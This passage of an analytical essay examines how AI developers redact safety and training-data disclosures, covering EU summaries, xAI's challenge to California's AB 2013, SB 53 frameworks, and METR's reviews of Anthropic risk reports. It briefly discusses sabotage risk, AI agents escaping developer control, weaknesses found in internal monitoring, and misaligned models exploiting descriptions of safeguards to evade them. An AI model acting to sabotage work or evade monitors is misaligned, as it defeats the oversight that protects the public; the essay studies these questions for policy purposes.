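A list of site names might help competitors a little, but they can crawl the same public sites themselves. The list also would not show how a company filtered the data or weighted each source, and most of the know-how is probably in those choices. Website owners would learn considerably more, including whom to ask for payment or sue. Fear of copyright claims therefore seems a better explanation for this omission than fear of competitors, though both could have played a part.

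The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades the European summaries for transparency and usefulness. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The best grades went mostly to small or publicly backed developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The lab marks companies down for leaving optional fields empty, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke the law. Developers that use open or licensed data find the form easier to complete and have less to fear from competitors and copyright owners.

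Enforcement seems to have strongly affected whether companies published anything. In January 2026, five months after the duty began to apply, researchers using this method found only four published summaries, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 in the week after the Commission gained the power to fine. The lab has since found 80, although another 46 models still seem to lack one. Some of the growth comes from new models, but the companies had long known about the duty, and many published only once they could be fined for breaking it. The threat of fines evidently increased the number of summaries more than it improved their quality.

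### xAI's trade-secret claim

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued California's Attorney General to challenge AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published its own statement, which it described as high-level and free of trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require much more and would show competitors how it trains its models.

On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend the California law while the case continues, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). The state had argued that xAI had no right to sue, but the judge disagreed because California would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. To get the suspension, xAI had to show that it would probably win on at least one of three constitutional arguments.

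xAI's main argument was that trade secrets are private property, which the Constitution does not let the government take without compensation. The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret but found that xAI had described its secrets too abstractly. Courts require a company to describe its secrets precisely enough to separate them from what everyone in the field knows. xAI wrote that AI companies' datasets overlap and that the differences between them matter competitively, but it did not claim that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way.

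This is awkward for a company because the more precisely it describes a secret, the more it gives away. But courts can seal confidential evidence, so xAI could have tried to give the judge details without showing them to competitors. The decision shows that a general claim of competitive harm, which would satisfy several of the reporting exemptions, can fail once someone with authority asks for details. It doesn't prove that xAI had no secrets worth protecting.

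xAI came closer with its second argument, that California was unconstitutionally forcing it to speak. The judge thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps customers choose between products, and governments have more freedom to regulate that kind of speech. xAI replied that no customer could learn anything useful about a model from information about its training data, which the judge found hard to believe. There was a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but the test was whether it probably would.

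xAI's third argument was that the law is too vague because it does not define terms such as "dataset". The judge noted that xAI had used that word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. This argument is also in tension with the first, because if nobody can tell how much detail the law requires, it is hard to be sure that it requires companies to disclose trade secrets.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the institute, which works on free speech, filed a brief supporting the law in July 2026, and lists the written arguments as still under way. The original case also continues, so xAI could still offer better evidence about its secrets.

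xAI has published training summaries in Europe. The AI Accountability Lab gives its Grok 4.5 summary a C for both transparency and usefulness, slightly better than most of Anthropic's. The lab does not measure how much a summary helps competitors, and xAI may have left out everything it considers secret. But the company was evidently able to answer a more detailed set of questions than California's.

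### The legal framework and the voluntary policy

The documents that SB 53 requires concern how dangerous a model is, whereas training data mostly raises copyright and privacy issues. Companies had less reason to fear this law at first, because much of what it requires was already public. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes an analyst at Georgetown University who thought the affected companies were "basically already doing these things". It also reports that companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under the law.

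Under SB 53, a company must now obey its published framework. Anthropic already had a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and then published a separate "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes. The AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin, in criticisms that thezvi reproduces, called the framework weaker than the voluntary policy and complained that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, the company's own use of its models.

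SB 53 gives companies a reason to write two documents, the legally required framework and a separate voluntary policy. A company can be fined for breaking a promise in the framework, even if the promise turns out to be impractical, while a voluntary policy is easier to change. A careful lawyer would therefore put as few firm commitments as possible in the framework. The conduct Calvin complains about may also comply fully with SB 53, which requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company but does not limit that use.

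Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin at length. According to thezvi, he defended the compliance framework and a recent revision of the voluntary policy as necessary for flexibility. Calvin had criticised that revision for dropping commitments to slow down or stop development if Anthropic could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one California passed.

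Companies can reasonably want flexibility when models change every few months. That is a reason to make few promises, but it has nothing to do with trade secrets. A commitment to test a model before employees use it would reveal very little to a competitor. Fear of fines doesn't fully explain the small number of promises either, because $1 million is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. Its lawyers may worry more about the publicity of an official finding, or about private lawsuits that cite the framework.

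Anthropic has published its stricter commitments, but it has kept them out of the document that California can enforce. This gap is in some ways easier to deal with than the omissions in the training-data statements, because a regulator or journalist can compare the two public documents line by line. A company that had never published a voluntary policy could write an equally cautious framework without anyone noticing what was missing.

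Anthropic has also filed an S-1 with the SEC, according to thezvi. A company files an S-1, which includes the prospectus for investors, before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue if an omission makes the prospectus misleading, and Anthropic must follow the older rules on describing risks and on filing and redacting contracts. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, and the prices in such contracts would interest suppliers and competitors as much as they would shareholders.

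The prospectus and the safety framework give Anthropic's lawyers opposite incentives. A long list of warnings in a prospectus, as in an annual report, helps protect the company from lawsuits, whereas the state could punish the company for breaking any commitment it adds to the framework. The prospectus could therefore list many more dangers than the framework commits to address, even if neither document contains a false statement.

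## AI risk reports read in both public and unredacted form

In a risk report, a developer makes a case for how much danger its AI models pose. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has read several of these reports in fuller versions than the public can see. The companies invited METR to review the reports and agreed with it on what it could publish. Its reviews therefore show what developers leave out when they largely set their own terms, but are less useful for judging how developers comply with laws such as SB 53.

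### Anthropic's early reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for duties the company might later have under its voluntary safety policy. It rates the risk as very low but not fully negligible.

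Anthropic supplied METR with redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both versions can judge the company's argument and how much of it the public can follow. FDA researchers were in a similar position when they compared rejection letters with press releases, but no drug company had chosen them to do so.

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report in early 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. The nonpublic evidence that METR (2026) lists for its review includes a version of the report with five additional passages. The number of passages doesn't show how important the omissions are, since a single missing sentence could contain the test result that the whole argument depends on.

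Anthropic also revised the report while METR was reviewing it. METR read versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to match the March version in content, though not word for word. METR promised to update its review if changes materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, readers could not be sure that the reviewer had judged the report they were reading.

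Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026 had a section on automated research, the risk that AI will take over much of the work of improving AI. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the section contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. Its argument relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey, but Anthropic published only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It did not consider whether Anthropic was right to publish only summaries.

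METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Publishing all the evidence would have revealed these faults but not fixed them, because they are in the evidence itself.

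A report can keep most of its evidence from readers without any visible redactions. Summarising a survey, for example, is a form of aggregation that doesn't mark where material was left out.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. The companies let METR test internal models and read the reasoning the models write out before they answer, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a say over which non-public evidence it could publish.

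When a company approves the evidence a report can use, rather than redacting the finished report, the public text may not show that a fact was left out. METR addressed this with a redaction statement, a public note in which an outside reviewer says whether material is missing and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted additional information that was important to the report's conclusions.

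This statement is much more useful than a company's own assurance, since METR had seen the missing material and had less reason to play it down. But it covers only what mattered to METR's conclusions about AI agents, and an investor or a customer might have cared about something else. It also covers only what the companies had shown METR.

The report exposed each company's information to its closest competitors, so proprietary costs should have been unusually high. If METR could still publish nearly everything its conclusions rested on, much safety evidence must be fairly harmless to release. But METR was answering a general question about four companies, which probably didn't require many technical details. It later asked a question much closer to Anthropic's commercial secrets.

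### Bad news that Anthropic chose to publish

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covered the period up to 15 July and raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what the outlet considers a more serious problem, that for eleven months the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover those chats.

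In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. A company that mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment would probably have withheld it. thezvi was moderately reassured, on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

METR was able to check part of that assumption, and on 20 October it published a review of the report's section on misalignment. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence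 suggested.

### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of better AI systems, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. The answer is also commercially valuable because any rival would like to know how Anthropic is using AI to speed up its research.

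METR got far more access than the public or, as far as is known, any earlier reviewer. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of that access, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, figures on computing power and staff, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Two of Anthropic's specialists also met METR frequently. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information because it was too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

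METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. It thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes seemed to have played a large part in late 2025.

The main published evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on it had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

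METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not already public. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to tell readers whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

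According to thezvi, the missing material includes the analysis of possible obstacles and a detailed description of the data METR used. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) also lists indicators of progress in algorithms and forecasts for future models among the omissions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates of the acceleration.

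Some of the evidence that Anthropic let through is weak. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier they had reported about half that gain. METR found such answers hard to interpret, and a reader who relied on them alone would get a very different impression from METR's overall estimate of a doubling. (The two figures could both be right, since people may finish their own tasks much faster while the company still waits for experiments to run.)

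In the version of its report that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR says that limits on what it could discuss make the public rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. A table of the important evidence shows what METR could and could not discuss, and METR says it has described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in the table or elsewhere in the text. Readers therefore know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing.

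thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence does. This may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it all together. Reading the full report might have left outsiders less certain. They would at least have been able to see which of METR's judgements were close calls.

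### Two meanings of "twice as fast"

Anthropic said in its August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Less than three months later, METR estimated that the pace had doubled. This does not contradict Anthropic's statement, because METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared research done with AI to the same research done without it.

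Suppose the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI caused three-quarters of the increase. Without AI, the pace would now be 1.25, so AI is multiplying it by 2/1.25, or 1.6. Anthropic's statement would then be true even if METR's estimate were exactly right. Counting any help that AI was already giving before October 2025 would raise the multiple, perhaps above 2. Anthropic's report also described an earlier period than METR's estimate.

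"Not yet twice as fast" is true of a company with a multiple of 1.1 and of one with a multiple of 1.9. In Milgrom's terms, it is a truthful report that leaves most of the possibilities open. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment. If both statements refer to the same measure, the multiple was between 1.5 and 2, which is much more informative than either statement alone. Publishing a range like that in August would have told competitors very little about Anthropic's methods.

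### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post on the day METR published its report. In the post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and risk showing other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger that METR was worried about.

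The commercial argument is plausible. Anthropic seems to have removed mostly information a competitor could act on, such as which research methods were working and what obstacles the company expected. METR's conclusion that research had sped up would help a competitor much less, and it stayed in the public report. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to hide the danger, it would have cared more about removing the conclusion than the details.

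However, the terms Anthropic had accepted did not let it remove METR's overall conclusions. The conclusion may not have been bad news for the company either, since it was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may well like to hear that a company is progressing twice as fast as before. But it was awkward for Anthropic's safety policy, because Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

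In the roadmap argument, McCandlish goes further than the usual claim of competitive harm and argues that society loses if rival AI developers speed up. One of the best replies to the usual claim is that customers may gain when, for example, a steelmaker's rivals learn from its cost schedule. If McCandlish is right, that reply doesn't work here. The argument also gives Anthropic a safety reason to delete the same passages it has a commercial reason to delete, and an outsider can't tell from the public report which reason led to any particular deletion.

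The argument is somewhat uncomfortable coming from Anthropic, whose own research has been accelerating, because secrecy keeps other developers from catching up but doesn't slow Anthropic down. If the details never come out, policymakers who want to slow the whole industry will also find it harder to work out what to limit.

### Parliament asks for the full text

Asking for the information on behalf of a non-competitor is one way to separate the reasons for redaction. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. According to Faisal, Byrne was willing to receive the missing material in another form and wanted to know the basis for each redaction.

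Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions had removed highly commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other AI developers. White added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and was still assessing the trade-off between secrecy and verification. The letter gives this explanation for all the redactions. It may be accurate, but readers cannot use it to test any particular omission, as with voestalpine's sentence about its interests.

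Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case against publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Byrne also thought that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

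Byrne's point about confidentiality is strong, because the committee doesn't build AI models. Anthropic's stated reason applies to a confidential copy only if the copy might leak. That risk is real, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic had already accepted some such risk when it let METR see the data. It could also let committee members read the report under supervision without giving them a copy.

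### Who controls what reviewers publish

The public knows how much Anthropic redacted only because METR was allowed to disclose it. Reviewers aren't always allowed to do this. In an earlier project, METR and Redwood Research, another AI-safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact to remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose any redactions, but said they expected more transparency in future.

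Investors in Dye's model can't tell whether a silent manager has anything to hide, and readers of that summary have a similar problem. The summary described several vulnerabilities, so OpenAI didn't suppress all the bad news, but readers can't tell whether it removed nothing important or most of what mattered, as Anthropic did in November when it removed METR's most informative evidence. METR announced Anthropic's redactions, which made Anthropic look more secretive than OpenAI even though readers know more about what Anthropic removed.

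The terms were changing quickly that autumn. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were on 5 October still seeking strict editorial control, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed three days later. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said its standard practice lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions, which the reviewers in its summer pilot could not do.

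On 15 October, Anthropic described three levels of access for evaluators, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out. METR is at the highest level, with six people who have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to McCandlish, the November assessment began well before this arrangement and is separate from it. The agreements differ considerably:

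| Arrangement | What the company can keep out | What reviewers can tell the public about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company report | Non-public evidence it does not approve | Whether redacted information was important to the conclusions |
| OpenAI's monitoring pilot | Sensitive information, from what is already a broad summary | Nothing independently |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information, but not the overall conclusions about risk | Whether it made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
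| Anthropic's first level of access | Anything, since reviewers need approval to publish | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second and third levels | Redactions only; "narrowly defined" ones in METR's case | They can publicly challenge redactions |

The right to challenge a redaction lets a reviewer say publicly that it was unjustified. METR did not make that judgment in its earlier redaction statements. In the November report, it told readers that important evidence was missing, but not whether Anthropic had been right to remove it. A challenge from a reviewer who knows the material would give outsiders the best available evidence that the company's reason was a pretext. Anthropic may also redact less to avoid such a challenge.

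SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons under the first level. The case for withholding details from that chapter is unusually strong because they could help someone build a weapon. But SecureBio also needs Anthropic's permission to publish its views on how well the company manages the danger, and it could often state those views without dangerous details.

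### How much weight the reviews can bear

All the risk reports that METR lists among its reviews are Anthropic's. Google and Meta appear only in the four-company report. Anthropic volunteered for most of the scrutiny it received, which probably makes it unrepresentative. A developer with worse safeguards, or less interest in a reputation for safety, would have more reason to decline. So the reviews can show that a fairly open developer withholds important evidence, but readers can learn little from them about how much other developers withhold.

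METR also depends on the companies it reviews. Donations fund it and it accepts no payment for this work, but AI companies have given it free access to their models. Money may not be the main problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But donors can't give it access to a company's internal data. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the Commons committee heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed right to such access. An evaluator that expects to ask a company for more access next year therefore has a reason to avoid offending it.

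Some evidence suggests that this hasn't silenced METR. It found Anthropic's February argument inadequate in a review published in May, and by August it was working inside the company. But if METR softened a criticism in a draft or decided not to ask a question, outsiders would not know.

Even METR doesn't see all the evidence, because an unredacted report contains only what the developer chose to write. For the November assessment, Anthropic decided which data and interview topics were too sensitive to share. METR's redaction statements cover evidence that it saw but could not publish. If Anthropic had also withheld the most damaging evidence from METR, METR could have reported that it was refused something, but not whether that evidence would have changed the conclusions.

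## How far the pattern carries over to AI developers

Most of the evidence on withholding comes from drug makers, shale drillers, manufacturers and other companies outside AI. AI developers face many of the same pressures, but much of the risk from their work falls on people who aren't shareholders, and some of the information they withhold could be dangerous to publish.

### Conditions that carry over

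Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and they can copy each other's methods quickly. A steelmaker might need a new mill to use a rival's better rolling method, but an AI developer can try a rival's training method on computers it already has. Proprietary costs should therefore be high, as they were for the drillers who copied each other's mixtures. They should also fall quickly, because a method is no longer worth hiding once every rival has adopted it.

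Aggregation is also less useful with so few companies. California's Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymised information from incident reports, once a year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Anonymity would hide each firm among thousands, but if only five developers report and one has just had a well-known accident, readers can guess which entry is about it. Officials may therefore keep the summaries very general.

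The duties are also loosely defined. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that SB 53 and the European code of practice both cover developers' internal use of their models, but neither specifies what information about that use to disclose. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). The law firm ZwillGen warns developers that misleading disclosures may now bring civil liability, and cautions them against excessive redaction. Both warnings give lawyers another reason to prefer general wording.

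Anthropic has largely acknowledged this worry, telling investors in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

Officials also know less than the companies they supervise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law trusts developers, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government is then supposed to verify their claims. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no mechanism in the California or New York law for checking the summaries that developers submit. Officials must accept these as written, whereas an FDA reviewer has the company's trial data.

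Hiring more experts would only partly solve this. Accountants disagree about provisions but share a definition of them. For AI, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

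### Nobody to punish silence

Unravelling works because investors pay less for shares in a firm that withholds information. Anthropic has had a share price since 19 November 2026, when it began trading on Nasdaq. It had sold shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

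A share price reflects only what shareholders stand to lose. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would do $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion. Shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, even if courts make the company pay everything it has, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion. The share price would fall by about 1%, reflecting only a fiftieth of the expected damage. The accident could also harm shareholders personally, but selling their shares would not make them any safer.

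Investors would still care about a test result that might delay a product or provoke a regulator. The company should lose very little by staying silent about other dangers. Anthropic's prospectus fits this pattern quite well. Its risk section takes up about 30% of the filing and covers catastrophes, rogue agents and job losses, but Chakravorti observes that it treats these harms as possible costs to Anthropic. The section mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of human skills not at all. Securities law can lead a company to list many dangers without telling the public how large any of them is.

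Safety evidence also overlaps with commercial secrets much more in AI than in most industries. A steelmaker can publish its accident rate without revealing how it makes steel, but an AI model's high score at finding software flaws shows both how dangerous the model is and how good it is. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and both help outsiders predict what the company's next model could do. Even METR's employee-like access excludes the models' architecture, according to CNA.

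The ISSB could refuse companies an exemption for information about risks because it thought their secrets were mostly about opportunities. AI laws can't separate risks from secrets so easily, because exempting every trade secret may also exempt the central evidence about danger.

### Reasons to expect more openness

Some developers published safety documents before any law required them to, and Anthropic has since voluntarily disclosed problems with its own safeguards. Part of the reason may be commercial. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If customers prefer a developer they consider safe, they can stop buying from one that withholds safety information, even when shareholders don't penalize the omission.

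Published ratings might help them do so. The nonprofit SaferAI scored developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high nine months earlier. But SaferAI's chief executive notes that companies at first had not even written down their plans, so some of the progress may have come from documenting plans rather than safer conduct.

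Voluntary openness has also lapsed under pressure. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Until Google published its results, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done any safety testing, which is the doubt in Dye's model. Google had promised to publish reports on significant new models.

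The value of a reputation for safety gives a company an incentive to look safe, but not always to be informative. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" how much the company's research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

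### When publication is itself dangerous

A steelmaker that publishes its costs may lose money, but it endangers nobody. AI developers can argue that some disclosures would.

If a developer publishes the attacks that its monitoring misses, attackers can use them, and the monitored model might too. Charnock and colleagues mention misaligned models exploiting descriptions of safeguards to evade them, a risk that accounting boards never had to consider.

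Anthropic's race argument for its redactions was that revealing details of its methods would speed up rivals. Charnock and colleagues warn that a disclosure could add to the race even without giving away methods. If a company reveals that it has moved a large share of its computing power to automated research, competitors may feel compelled to do the same.

A law that forced AI developers to publish a training method could do serious harm even if nobody had any sympathy for their lost sales. Suppose that publishing the method would cost its developer $100 million in lost sales and let every other company build dangerous models several months sooner. A developer that cared only about profit would consider the lost sales but not the danger to everyone, so it would guard the method too little. The argument doesn't require the developer to be unusually responsible, only that rivals would use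 the method and that faster progress is more dangerous.

The trouble, as with Anthropic's redactions, is that a purely commercial developer would delete the same passages. For some kinds of information the motives do diverge, and there a developer's choices are more revealing:

- **Safety methods.** A technique that makes models safer without making them more capable may be commercially valuable, but a developer worried about the race should want its rivals to have it.
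- **Accidents.** Other developers could avoid repeating a failure if they knew about it, much as drug makers could learn from deaths in a rival's trial. Some accounts would also help attackers, but many would mostly embarrass the company.
- **Confidential copies.** As with Parliament's request, the race argument has little force against officials who don't build models.

A developer that is open in all three cases deserves more trust when it redacts details of its research. Even then, outsiders would be judging its general honesty and could not check the redaction itself.

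### What competitors and the public would learn

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outsiders know particularly little about models that companies use only internally, but accepts that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires limits on disclosure. To work out where those limits should be, Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions about models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code or testing other models, and weigh the benefits and risks of answering them. No developer has yet tried their framework as a whole.

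**Capabilities.** Competitors have the most to gain from disclosures about capabilities. A developer that explains how an internal model relates to its public ones may reveal a new training run long before release, and figures on computing power reveal its research strategy. Without this information, though, overseers can miss a sudden jump in ability until the model is already in use. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting a short time before publishing which family a model belongs to, and giving relative rather than raw figures for computing power. They would also have companies report scores on a few public tests at least every 90 days. Such scores are evidently not too sensitive to publish, since Anthropic published detailed results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a leap in its hacking abilities. However, the tests may soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

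**Usage.** A description of exactly where models work in the training process could show a competitor a new way to use them. A competitor would gain much less from knowing how long models work without human direction, or what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Without these figures, an overseer can't judge how far an error or an act of sabotage might spread before anyone noticed. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a high degree of autonomy could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. If a company details which tasks its models perform but omits how much of their work people check, concern about competitors is a poor explanation for the omission.

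Disclosing details of safeguards helps attackers more than competitors. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour from monitors and filters meant to catch particular violations. Developers can usually describe the training without exposing a weakness, but they should share details of the monitors and filters only with trusted outsiders. There is some evidence that this works. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic might have left open had it kept the system entirely to itself. Developers can still tell the public how often attacks succeed without publishing the successful ones.

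**Governance** information covers which uses a company forbids, who may use its internal models, what behaviour it watches for and how it will respond. Competitors would gain almost nothing from most of this, but without it overseers couldn't tell whether a company has a plan at all. The risks Charnock and colleagues take most seriously are embarrassment and the chance that companies might examine themselves less closely if they had to publish what they found. The second concern is reasonable and supports keeping some internal reviews confidential, but it doesn't justify withholding the rules themselves.

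Charnock and colleagues are perhaps too generous in recommending high-level public summaries for all four kinds of sensitive information, including information that is sensitive mainly because it looks bad. AB 2013 also required a high-level summary, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied theirs in very general terms. Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions, one from each category. Only the one about human review of training changes requires a figure, and a company could answer the other three truthfully with a page of boilerplate.

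They also think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published framework is a record of their claims that others can later check. But checking can expose a misleading claim only if the claim is specific.

### How well the remedies would work

The most obvious remedy is to give officials the full information and the public a summary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. Current laws don't really test this approach, because California and New York ask for summaries even in confidential filings. For models used only internally, European officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's processes, though they can request more.

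Full reports would also achieve little unless officials can act on them. The FDA could withhold a drug's failings from the public and still protect patients by refusing to approve it. An official who learns that a model is dangerous but can't restrict it protects nobody, and the public doesn't know to complain. The federal testing programme, for example, has a confidential framework, and neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say which companies took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

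Companies could also be required to justify their confidentiality claims and renew them periodically. American chemical companies withdrew nearly all of the few claims that EPA challenged before the 2016 reform, and xAI could not describe its trade secrets precisely enough to persuade a judge. Both cases suggest that some claims fail when companies are asked to justify them. SB 53 requires companies to give reasons for redactions but sets no expiry date. Ten years, the period for chemicals, would be far too long for AI. A better rule might set a different period for each type of redaction, perhaps a year for a training method and longer for an attack that still works. It is too early to know how many claims companies would renew.

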